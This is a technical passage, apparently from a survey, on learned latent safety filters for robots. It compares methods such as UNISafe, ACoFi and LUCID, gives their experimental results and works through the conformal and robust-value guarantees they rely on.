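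They therefore group similar latent states and bin similar actions. Each combination of a group and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action.

For example, suppose the recordings fall into three cells. The first contains 50 safe actions, the second 30 safe actions and 1 unsafe one, and the third 20 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones. The overlap is 50%, because 50 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one.

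The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter with one decision per cell has to refuse if it accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions. In the example, the second and third cells contain recorded unsafe actions, so the filter has to refuse everything in them, including 50 safe actions. It can accept everything in the first cell. The same reasoning applies to any number of cells.

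The measure is strict, since one unsafe action in the second cell rules out 30 safe ones. It also depends on cell size. For any encoder, the overlap would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell and 100% if all actions shared one. Comparisons between encoders are therefore meaningful only if they use the same data and the same numbers of groups and bins.

### Three places to use the safety labels

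Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs of a latent safety filter in the maze. The designs differ in which part of the system learns from the safety labels:

- In the first, the world model trains without labels, and a classifier learns from the labels using the world model's latent state.
- In the second, the world model also has to predict the labels during its own training.
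- In the third, the world model again trains without labels, and a separate encoder learns from the labels alone. Its latent state has 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two.

The data came from 3,000 simulated episodes of 60 random actions each. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided each latent space into 100 groups and the actions into 9 bins. They then trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent state and calibrated it with δ = 0.02.

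| | World model without labels | World model with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted among those unsafe only because of the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of the unsafe actions, and the two rates slightly above 2% are within two standard errors of it. The filters came this close to the 2% level even though the encoders and classifiers were trained on earlier labels, which counted only collisions during the braking after an action. The final labels also counted collisions during the action itself.

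At this level, the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Its overlap was also the lowest with 50 or 200 groups instead of 100, although the values changed. With 200 groups, the overlap was 84–86% for the world model without labels, 78–81% for the one with labels and 37% for the separate encoder.

The calibrated filters refused far fewer safe actions than one might expect from the overlap, because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell and may accept a few unsafe actions. The overlap is therefore not a lower limit on how many safe actions such filters refuse.

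The refusal rate also depends on how well the classifier uses the information it receives. The same classifier trained on the simulator's full state, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of the safe actions, compared with 16.1% with the separate encoder. No encoder can provide more information than the full state, so the difference between the designs isn't due to missing information alone.

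The filters refused more safe actions at stricter levels. At δ = 0.2, all three refused about 4% of them. At δ = 0.002, the two filters that use the world model's latent state refused 67% and 64%, and the one with the separate encoder refused 28%. The 100-step episode above would need a level four times stricter than δ = 0.002.

Finally, Mootz and colleagues had a planner steer the ball to a goal in 150 episodes. The ball braked whenever the filter refused an action. In 109 of the episodes, the block left the ball a path to the goal. The goal and timeout rates are calculated over these 109 episodes, and the collision rates over all 150.

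| Filter | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full simulator state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| World model without labels | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer collisions. But about 7% of its episodes still ended in a collision, more than with either of the other two designs. Those two may have had fewer collisions partly because they stopped the planner so often, leaving the ball standing still.

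The theorem limits the risk of a single step, so it is consistent with a 7% collision rate over these episodes of up to 60 actions. It doesn't cover the planner runs anyway, because the calibration failures came from random actions and a planner chooses its actions deliberately. Mootz and colleagues leave planned actions to future work. Their results come from one simulated maze, with one training run for each of the two world models.

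## Correcting the filter while it runs

A threshold set from held-out failures stays fixed even if the robot's situation changes and the calibration no longer applies. But a running robot collects new evidence, because its cameras record what actually happens a fraction of a second after each prediction.

Three methods use different signals to check whether a filter's learned parts can be trusted while it runs. UNISafe, by Seo and colleagues, measures how much several networks' predictions of the same thing differ. ACoFi, by Huriot and colleagues, compares an action's estimated value with a second estimate of that value one step later. Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the latent state the world model predicts and the one the encoder computes from the next observation.

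### Disagreement among several predictors

UNISafe treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It works as follows:

1. Train the world model as usual and then leave it unchanged.
2. Train an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Seo and colleagues used ten networks for the Dubins car and five for a robot arm. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and differ where they are scarce.
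3. Compute the disagreement u for each latent state and action. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all these predictions mixed together, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.
4. Set a limit u_max from held-out recordings.
5. Train the safety value function with the margin min{ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement is above the limit.
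6. While the robot runs, switch to the safety policy if the proposed action has too much disagreement or too low a value. If the safety policy's own action also has too much disagreement, halt and ask a person for help.

The subtraction in the third step separates missing knowledge from randomness. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the outcome is random but u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is large.

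Because of the fifth step, UNISafe's value function learns to avoid unfamiliar situations several time steps ahead, just as it learns to avoid spills. UNISafe therefore does more than detect when a situation is unfamiliar.

The disagreement has to be measured over the step from one state to the next, because a world model often predicts a familiar state after an unfamiliar action. In a test where the car never entered the forbidden region in the recordings, Seo and colleagues also tried a filter that measured how unusual the predicted state alone was. It judged 44% of unsafe states safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

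In the same test, raising the limit by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states judged safe from 5% to 56%. The researchers had set the original limit so that, with a probability of at least 95%, a new trajectory like the recorded ones has at most 5% of its steps above the limit. This bounds false alarms but not the wrong predictions that the ensemble fails to detect.

### UNISafe's own results

UNISafe helps most when the recordings have gaps. With recordings of 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, an ordinary latent safety filter misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states, the safety policy avoided the obstacle in 82% of runs with UNISafe and 63% without it. Over all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the success rates were about equal, at 97% and 98%. With 500 random drives instead of 50, the two filters' value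 functions were equally accurate.

Seo and colleagues used two task policies to pull the middle block out of a simulated stack. One had learned by trial and error and the other by imitating recordings.

| Task policy | Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Trial and error | Ordinary | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Trial and error | UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
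| Imitation | None | 44% | 4% | 52% |
| Imitation | Ordinary | 51% | 7% | 42% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 15% | 28% | 57% |

With the imitation policy, UNISafe prevented about two thirds of the failures, but most of those attempts ended unfinished instead of succeeding. With the first policy, a simpler measure of disagreement, which didn't separate out randomness, lowered the failure rate to 18% but also left 28% of attempts unfinished.

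On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had made a Jenga tower collapse. About 41 of the replays still failed with the ordinary filter, compared with about 4 with UNISafe.

The method depends on wrong predictions causing disagreement. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can stay low while the error grows. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving model whose ensemble did no better than chance at detecting obstacles missing from the model's predictions. Seo and colleagues add that their ensemble is separate from the world model, so it may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

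### Adaptive conformal inference

The other two methods check predictions against later information and use adaptive conformal inference to adjust how cautious the filter is based on the observed errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this procedure for data whose distribution changes over time.

Each prediction comes with an allowance q_t for its error. Once the true result is known, the prediction counts as a miss if its error was larger than the allowance. The user chooses the share of misses to aim for, δ. The procedure keeps a working level δ_t, sets q_t so that a share 1 − δ_t of past errors lies within it, and then updates the level:

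δ_(t+1) = δ_t + λ(δ − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size (unrelated to the λ of λ-Reachability). For example, with δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.04, which makes the next allowance larger. Each success raises the level by 0.01. One miss and four successes therefore leave the level unchanged, which corresponds to a miss rate of 20%.

The guarantee has a short proof. If δ_t falls to zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the next prediction can't be a miss. If δ_t reaches 1, the procedure forces a miss. The level therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

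δ_(T+1) − δ_1 = λ(δT − number of misses)

Since the left side is bounded, the number of misses can never be far from δT:

|share of misses − δ| ≤ (max{δ_1, 1 − δ_1} + λ) / (λT)

With δ_1 = 0.2 and the numbers above, the right side is 17/T, so the share of misses is within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000.

The proof makes no assumption about the data, but it also doesn't rely on allowances being large when errors are large, so it guarantees nothing about any particular moment. Suppose a robot's prediction errors shrink steadily for 80 steps, so every prediction is within its allowance and the level climbs from 0.2 to 1. If each new error is then larger than all the earlier ones, the next 25 predictions can all be misses before the level returns to zero. The guarantee still holds, since 25 misses in 105 steps is 24%.

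Stronger statements about short periods need stronger assumptions. Gibbs and Candès also proved such a result, but according to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), it requires three conditions that can't reasonably be expected to hold in practice, such as knowing the size of the change in advance. The 2022 paper removes these conditions, but turning its result into a statement about the probability of a miss at a given time requires assuming that this probability changes smoothly with the level.

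The long-run guarantee also has a drawback when all the data come from one distribution. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out that with a constant step size the allowance moves after every observation, so the probability of a miss keeps fluctuating. Suppose each new error exceeds a perfect allowance with a probability of exactly 20%. Over 10,000 steps, chance alone would typically make the number of misses differ from 2,000 by about 40. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above keeps the difference to at most 17, so it has to move away from the perfect allowance to offset earlier runs of too many or too few misses. Gui and colleagues prove that any method with such a tight long-run limit has a drawback of this kind.

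### ACoFi compares the value function with its training target

ACoFi uses a network Q(z, a) that scores an action a in the latent state z directly. The value V(z) is the highest score of any action. After each step, the filter does the following:

1. Encode the new observation to get the latent state z_(t+1).
2. Compute the number towards which training would have moved the last score, R_t = (1 − γ)ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ℓ(z_t), V(z_(t+1))}. This is the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation, with the latent state that actually followed in place of a predicted one.
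3. Compute the gap max{Q(z_t, a_t) − R_t, 0}. It is positive only if the earlier score was too optimistic compared with the later estimate.
4. Use adaptive conformal inference on these gaps to get a new allowance q.
5. Let the task policy act only if the score of its next action is at least q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z_(t+1)). Otherwise, use the safety policy.

With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and a current margin of 1, the required score is 0.118 if the allowance is zero and 0.318 if it is 0.2. After too many misses, the allowance becomes infinite and the safety policy takes over.

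Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a learned value below ε on at most a share δ of all steps. The proof doesn't support their further claim that the same limit holds when only the steps on which the task policy acts are counted. In one of their tests with δ = 0.2, the safety policy acted on about 424 of 1,000 steps, which left about 576 for the task policy. If all 200 of the low values that the limit allows occurred on the task policy's steps, they would make up about 35% of those steps.

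The researchers tested ACoFi with a simulated Dubins car that had to reach a goal five times per run while avoiding two obstacles. In the hardest setting, its speed and steering varied randomly at every step. Of the roughly 600 steps in a run, the learned value was below the threshold of 0.1 on an average of 17.8 without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed-threshold filter and 2.4 with ACoFi. Without disturbances, the averages were 15.0, 1.2 and zero, but ACoFi used the safety policy about twice as often as the fixed-threshold filter did.

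The differences were larger in a simulated driving task with fixed and moving obstacles. In 1,000 steps, the learned value was too low on 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at δ = 0.2. Both filters cut the number of goals the car reached per run from 5.9 to about 1.2.

Huriot and colleagues measured safety with the filter's own learned value function rather than by counting collisions, so a dangerous state counts as safe in their results if the function gives it a safe value. The simulator also supplied the true distance to the nearest obstacle as the training margin, so the tests don't include classifier errors.

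### Searching around the predicted state

Cao and Bansal use a signal that doesn't involve the value function. Their filter repeats these steps:

1. Encode the current observation to get z_t, and measure its distance from the latent state ẑ_t that the world model had predicted for this moment.
2. Add this prediction error to the list of earlier ones, and use adaptive conformal inference to compute a radius q from them.
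3. Reduce the radius to q_max if it is larger.
4. Predict the latent state that would follow the task policy's action.
5. Search all latent vectors within the radius of this prediction for the one with the lowest value V.
6. Let the task policy act only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.6, and the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The lowest value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.45, which is above the threshold of 0.15 that Cao and Bansal used in simulation. Within a radius of 2, the lowest value is zero, so the safety policy acts. Poor recent predictions increase the radius, which makes the filter more cautious. The filter starts with the radius q_max because it has no errors to use yet.

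The search needs a maximum radius because many latent vectors don't correspond to any real scene, and a wide search would find some with very low values. Cao and Bansal set the radius from held-out trajectories. The search repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the value, so it may miss the lowest point. On the real robot, the search increased computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, still short enough for 15 decisions per second.

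### The slippery car

To compare the three signals, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a Dubins car, then added a slippery zone, absent from those drives, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The car entered the zone at step 10 on its way towards an obstacle.

With UNISafe, the disagreement among the ensemble's networks stayed below its limit until the car crashed. The networks had all learned from drives at the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. UNISafe never compares a prediction with what followed, so it had no other way to detect the change. Across the whole arena, the disagreement was about the same inside the slippery zone as outside.

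ACoFi's gap stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so the threshold didn't rise in time and the car crashed too. The gap compares two outputs of a value function trained only on sequences where the car moves at normal speed. If that function assigns 0.5 to two consecutive states from which a crash is unavoidable, the outputs are consistent and the gap is practically zero. In this run, the value function even rated the car as getting safer.

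The distance between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, because the car was no longer where the model predicted. The search radius grew, the lowest value within it fell, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal report no failure rates for this test, so it shows that the first two signals can fail but not how often. They also chose a change that their own signal is well suited to detect. An unexpected speed shows up in the next image, and in this test there was still time to turn. If the first wrong prediction is about the action that causes the accident, a filter that learns from its errors reacts too late. UNISafe can measure disagreement before the robot acts, so it can reject an unfamiliar action without trying it.

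### Manipulation in simulation and on a real arm

Cao and Bansal also compared the filters on a simulated arm that has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which ended in failure. In normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to those of the others. In one example, the ordinary filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far, while theirs intervened earlier. When the lowest-value latent state was turned back into an image, it showed a toppling vase.

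They then increased the prediction errors by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 and by giving the model observations up to four steps old. Their filter had the highest success rate under these changes and far fewer failures than ACoFi and the ordinary filter.

UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but left many tasks unfinished. Its disagreement repeatedly crossed the limit, the safety policy took over each time, and the arm stalled. In Seo and colleagues' own results for an imitation policy, 28% of attempts were also unfinished. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished under the changed conditions, partly because the task policy had never learned to continue after an intervention. They argue that an unfinished task does less harm than a toppled vase, since the robot can try again.

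A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions and ran every recording with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it left intact.

| Condition | Failures prevented |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | Many with all four filters |
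| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | Many with UNISafe and with Cao and Bansal's filter, few with ACoFi and the ordinary filter |
| Observations ten steps old | Most with Cao and Bansal's filter; the next best prevented half as many |

UNISafe did well in the second condition because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. In the third condition, the old images still looked familiar, and the ensemble's members agreed on wrong predictions. ACoFi's gap also stayed small.

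These comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods, and the real-arm results are based on 20 failed recordings per condition, so each recording counts for five percentage points. All the filters used the same threshold, although their values aren't directly comparable. In their Jenga test, Seo and colleagues had set a higher threshold for the ordinary filter than for UNISafe because the ordinary filter's values were inflated. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that replays also don't reveal UNISafe's main weakness, because a recording doesn't respond to interventions and so can't get stuck the way a task policy does.

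### How much the theorem allows

Cao and Bansal prove an upper bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius. This can happen because adaptive conformal inference produces too small a radius or because the maximum radius cuts it off. The theorem adds the bounds for these two cases.

In simulation, they aimed for 20% misses with a step size of 0.05. Over 100 steps, adaptive conformal inference can exceed this target by up to 17 percentage points. They set the maximum radius from 100 held-out trajectories so that, with a probability of at least 95%, no more than 10% of the errors on a new trajectory exceed it. The total is

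20% + 17% + 10% = 47%

With a probability of at least 95%, the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most 47 of 100 steps. The looser settings for the real arm give a weaker limit.

| | Probability that the limit holds | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Limit for very long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm | at least 95% | 47% | 32% | 30% |
| Real arm | at least 75% | 62% | 47% | 45% |

For the real arm, 100 steps take less than seven seconds.

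The same proof can give a somewhat tighter limit. The 17 points cover deviations in both directions, but only excess misses are dangerous. Since the working level starts at 0.2 and can't fall below −0.05, there can be at most 0.25/0.05 = 5 excess misses. The limits for 100 steps are then 35% in simulation and 50% on the real arm.

The part of the theorem about the maximum radius assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's interventions can violate this assumption if the held-out trajectories contain none. A slippery floor or delayed images also violate it, so the theorem doesn't cover the situations they designed the method for. In those situations, the error may exceed the maximum radius at every step. Without a maximum radius, the long-run guarantee would hold in any situation, but the robot might hardly be able to carry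 out its task.

### Covered predictions and actual failures

Even a radius that covered every prediction error wouldn't rule out failures. If the next latent state lies within the radius and the lowest learned value there is positive, the next state's learned value is positive too. But that value may be wrong, because the value function was trained with the same world model and a fallible classifier.

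The cart without brakes shows this. It rolls 1 cm per step, but the model predicts that it will stay put, so its learned value is its distance to the wall in metres. Suppose the radius is always 1 cm, which covers every prediction error. At 50 cm from the wall, the lowest value within the radius is 0.49. With a threshold of zero, the filter does not intervene until the cart is 1 cm from the wall, although the cart was certain to crash from the start. The search corrects for the error of one step, but the value function contains the accumulated effect of that error over all the later steps.

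The measured error can also be smaller than the true error. Cao and Bansal's encoder computes the observed latent state from both the new image and the predicted latent state, so a wrong prediction may shift the observed state towards the predicted one. The two states can even match perfectly until an accident happens if the encoder has discarded the quantity that makes the situation dangerous.

An early warning helps only if the safety policy can still prevent the failure, and that policy was trained in the same inaccurate world model. Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantees. Seo and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and they leave assurances for the whole filter to future work.

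## Training against the worst plausible prediction

The runtime corrections leave the value function unchanged. Even Cao and Bansal, who search for the worst outcome near each prediction, score it with a value function trained as if the world model's predictions were correct. The alternative is to account for wrong predictions while training the value function. At every training step, an opponent picks the worst next state from a set of plausible ones, and the safety policy learns to keep the robot safe despite that choice.

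### The origin in physical disturbances

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, trained safety policies this way for robots with known dynamics. Their dynamics f(s, a, d) have an extra input d, a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a modelling error, and the designer specifies how large it can get. The value function satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }

The minimum over d comes after the choice of a, so the opponent can choose the disturbance based on the robot's action. The value function, safety policy and opponent are three networks trained together in simulation. The opponent is updated more often than the safety policy. Training also alternates between the current opponent and earlier versions of it, so that the safety policy doesn't specialise against a single opponent.

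Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to solve the problem on a grid. The value function had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. The learned opponent was sometimes too weak, so 12% of the states from which the safety policy would fail in the true worst case looked safe when the policy played against this opponent. A weak opponent is more dangerous than a weak safety policy, which only makes a filter more cautious.

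A filter that relied on the sign of the learned value kept the car safe in 94% of runs against the worst possible disturbances, and another filter kept it safe in 100%. Before accepting an action, the second filter computed all the states the car could reach over the next 50 steps under any allowed disturbance, with the safety policy controlling the car. The proof of safety depends on this computation rather than on the learned value. The computation requires the equations of motion and a limit on the disturbance, and a latent safety filter has neither.

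### The same game inside a world model

Seo and Bajcsy call their version LUCID. It requires a world model that predicts a probability distribution p over the next latent state. An ordinary latent safety filter averages over this distribution:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of average of V(z′) with z′ drawn from p }

In LUCID, the opponent can replace p with any distribution q from a set F(z, a) of plausible alternatives:

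V_rob(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over q in F(z, a) of average of V_rob(z′) with z′ drawn from q }

In the fried-egg example, the model predicted a 10% chance of a flipped egg, and the average value was 0.8. If the set lets the opponent raise this chance to 50%, the value falls to 0. If the opponent can make the flip certain, the value is −1.

Suppose the set for the cart without brakes includes its true motion of 1 cm per step. The opponent can choose this motion at every step, so without a discount the robust value is correctly negative from the start. But with the same set, it would be negative even for a cart that actually stands still. The opponent can also change its choice from step to step, whereas the amount of oil on a spatula stays roughly the same during one serving.

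### Which predictions count as plausible

LUCID limits the opponent with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p and is zero if they are identical. Raising the chance of a flipped egg from 10% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.51, and making the flip certain gives 2.3. If the prediction is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a limit of ε lets the opponent shift its centre by up to σ√(2ε). The opponent can therefore shift the prediction further where σ is large, but only slightly where σ is small, even if the prediction there is wrong.

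A latent vector can be likely under the prediction and still not correspond to any real scene, so the divergence limit alone is not enough. A separate network scores how unusual each latent state is compared with the training data, and the opponent must avoid states that score above a second limit.

Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by applying conformal prediction to held-out trajectories. For the divergence limit, they compare each prediction with the latent distribution that the encoder computes once the next image arrives, and take the largest divergence in each trajectory. In the car experiments, they used 1,000 trajectories and set each limit so that a new trajectory has at least a 99% probability of staying within it at every step.

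The opponent is a network that adjusts the prediction's parameters, such as its mean and spread. It learns to lower the robust value and is penalized whenever it exceeds a limit. The safety policy and value function train on the resulting sequences.

The predicted spread mainly reflects randomness in the outcome. In *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, Seo (2026) treats missing knowledge as a separate problem and addresses it with UNISafe. LUCID's training also includes the disagreement penalty that Seo and colleagues developed for UNISafe.

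### When the set is too small or too large

The Dubins car whose steering reverses at random shows why the size of the set matters. An opponent that sees each turn can reverse it, so in the worst case the car can do no better than drive straight. If the line ahead of it crosses the obstacle, which has a radius of 0.25 m, the car then cannot avoid a collision, however far away the obstacle is. With reliable steering, it could wait until it was 0.68 m from the obstacle's centre before turning.

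Seo and Bajcsy trained a world model on 4,000 random drives and compared several filters built on it with the exact solution. They repeated the comparison with normal steering and a random drift of up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. In the table, false-safe rates are shares of the unsafe states, and false-unsafe rates are shares of the safe states.

| Filter | Steering: false safe | Steering: false unsafe | Drift: false safe | Drift: false unsafe |
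|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Worst of ten sampled predictions | 2.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| LUCID, half the divergence limit | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| LUCID, twice the divergence limit | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| LUCID, unusual states allowed | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

With half the limit, the set leaves out some of the reversed turns, and the filter misses about as many unsafe states as one that averages. With twice the limit, the opponent can choose motions the car can't make, and under drift the filter rejects nearly three quarters of the safe states. Allowing unusual latent states has a similar effect, since the opponent can then make a car driving straight appear to turn into the obstacle.

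The filter that took the worst of ten samples had fewer false-safe states than LUCID in both tests. Seo and Bajcsy argue that sampling can miss bad outcomes, but under drift the main fault of the worst-of-ten filter was excessive caution. LUCID led to fewer crashes when the filters were used during driving. In 1,000 runs, half of which used steering commands that would cause a crash in the worst case, the car with unreliable steering crashed in 11.4% of runs with the averaging filter, 6.1% with the worst of ten samples and 3.8% with LUCID. Under drift, the rates were 21.8%, 3.4% and 2.1%.

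### Why the robust value is a lower bound

Let π be any policy, and let g be any dynamics in the set, meaning that g's distribution over next states belongs to F(z, a) for every latent state and action. Seo and Bajcsy prove that the robust value of π never exceeds the value that π achieves under g:

V_rob(z) ≤ V_g(z) for every z

The proof uses the discounted equation for a fixed policy. Let T_g be the operation that computes the equation's right-hand side under g, and let T_rob be the same operation with the minimum over the opponent's choices.

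1. For any function V, T_rob V ≤ T_g V, because a minimum over the whole set can't exceed the result for one member.
2. T_g leaves V_g unchanged, so T_rob V_g ≤ V_g.
3. T_rob is monotone, so applying it again never raises the result.
4. Repeated applications converge to V_rob, which therefore can't be above V_g.

If the set contains the true dynamics, a wrong prediction can no longer make the exact robust value too high. Combining this with the earlier arguments for the other two errors gives a one-sided bound for the trained network:

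V̂(z) ≤ V(z) + ε_ℓ + ε_B / (1 − γ)

Here V is the best discounted value under the true dynamics and margin, and ε_B is the residual of the robust equation. The bound no longer has a dynamics term. With the numbers from the earlier example, the network's value can be too high by at most 0.10 at γ = 0.9, down from 0.28, and by at most 0.55 at γ = 0.99, down from 2.53.

This training allows for dynamics error by making the filter more cautious. For margins between −1 and 1, Seo and Bajcsy's analysis implies that the robust value can be up to γ√(2ε)/(1 − γ) lower than the ordinary one, where ε is the divergence limit. Even with ε = 0.005, this bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and rises to 9.9 at γ = 0.99, which is far more than the margin's full range of 2.

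### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the set to contain the truth for every latent state and action. Calibration only guarantees that a new trajectory stays within the limits with a certain probability, provided it is exchangeable with the held-out ones. This probability is an average, so the misses may be concentrated in dangerous situations. Seo and Bajcsy add that the opponent steers imagined sequences away from the calibration data, which may weaken the coverage further. They had 50 held-out trajectories for their real robot, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/51, or about 2% of trajectories.

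The theorem also describes the exact solution of the game, whereas LUCID approximates it by reinforcement learning. The opponent can adjust the prediction only in certain ways, and the penalties don't strictly keep it within the limits. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best strategies for both sides. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method for robots with known dynamics converges, but only locally. If LUCID's opponent misses a bad outcome, the learned value can be too high even when the set contains the truth. In the bound above, this error is part of ε_B, which can't be measured without knowing the opponent's best choice.

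Under the theorem, a discount factor close to 1 would leave almost no false-safe states if the set, the solution and the classifier were all exact. But in the car experiments, LUCID had false-safe rates of 4.6% and 6.6%. The tests don't show how much errors in each part contributed.

LUCID addresses only the world model's error, and only for outcomes the model has learned to represent. The classifier's error remains because both values in the theorem use the same learned margin. If the classifier doesn't recognise a flipped egg as a failure, the opponent gains nothing by flipping it. The value function's training error also remains, and the game makes it harder to control.

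The theorem also assumes that the latent state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, so it does not cover encoders that discard safety information, as in the maze of Mootz and colleagues. In the earlier example of a hidden coordinate that grows without affecting the latent state, every held-out prediction would be exactly right. The calibrated set would then contain only the model's own prediction, so the opponent could not choose a worse one.

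LUCID also can't work directly with a world model that predicts a single next state, such as the one for the Skittles bag, because that model provides no distribution to adjust.

### Sliding blocks in simulation

In a simulated task, a robot arm tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness vary between episodes, and the robot can't observe them. Seo and Bajcsy ran 2,000 episodes with each of two task policies, one trained with rewards and the other by imitation. Some episodes ended unfinished.

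| Filter | Reward policy: succeeded | Reward policy: failed | Imitation policy: succeeded | Imitation policy: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of several samples | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |
| LUCID, unusual states allowed | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |

The averaging filter made almost no difference, while LUCID reduced failures by more than 40%. The last row shows that an overly pessimistic filter can still be unsafe. With the reward policy, it prevented every success, yet 43% of episodes still failed. This is probably because the value function can't identify the safest action when it predicts that every action will lead to failure.

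Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful recordings under 20 physical settings each. The failure rate was 47% without a filter, 40% with the averaging filter and 11% with LUCID. LUCID kept 77 recordings free of failures in all 20 settings, compared with 11 for the averaging filter. But the success rate with LUCID was 34%, about the same as without a filter (33%), so most of the runs it kept from failing ended with the task unfinished.

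When the physical properties were fixed, LUCID still had a lower failure rate than the averaging filter, at 18% versus 39% for the reward policy and 25% versus 35% for the imitation policy. The uncertainty then came from the model's approximations and from small differences barely visible in the images. Training against an opponent can therefore also help with these errors, if they affect the predicted distribution.

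These filters used a discount factor of 0.95. With margins of 1 and −1, they could therefore miss failures 14 or more steps away, even if the game were solved perfectly.

### Serving a fried egg

A real robot arm had to serve a fried egg with a spatula without dropping or flipping it. Seo and Bajcsy trained the world model on 900 recordings in which a person controlled the arm. They varied the friction by using the spatula bare, with Scotch tape or with heavy-duty tape.

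They replayed 20 successful and 30 failed recordings on each of the three surfaces, for 150 runs per method. They report that LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%, or from 66 failures to 20 if the rates cover all 150 runs. It is unclear from their summary whether the 44% is the rate with no filter or with the averaging filter. The averaging filter prevented failures only on some surfaces, while LUCID had lower failure rates on all three. In another 20 trials with each of two task policies, LUCID also improved the success rate more than the averaging filter did.

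The opponent can also help a robot choose among several plans without a safety filter. A task policy proposed eight sequences of 16 actions, the opponent made the prediction for each one worse, and the robot carried out the sequence with the best predicted outcome after this change. The score for each outcome combined the failure margin with another model's estimate of progress on the task, so the test measured more than safety. The number of successes in 20 trials rose from 7 to 14. If the true success rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Choosing by the unaltered predictions did no better than the task policy alone.

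## What can be claimed for the whole pipeline

A developer could use several of the methods above to obtain a separate guarantee for each part of a robot's filter. Whether these combine into a guarantee for the whole robot depends on which situations each one covers. The developer could instead test the finished robot without analyzing the parts separately.

### Adding failure rates

Suppose that, in tests on recorded lifts of a bag, the world model, the failure classifier and the value function each make a serious mistake in 1% of decisions. If these rates also hold when the robot is in use, at least one part makes a serious mistake in at most 3% of decisions, the sum of the three rates, however the mistakes are related.

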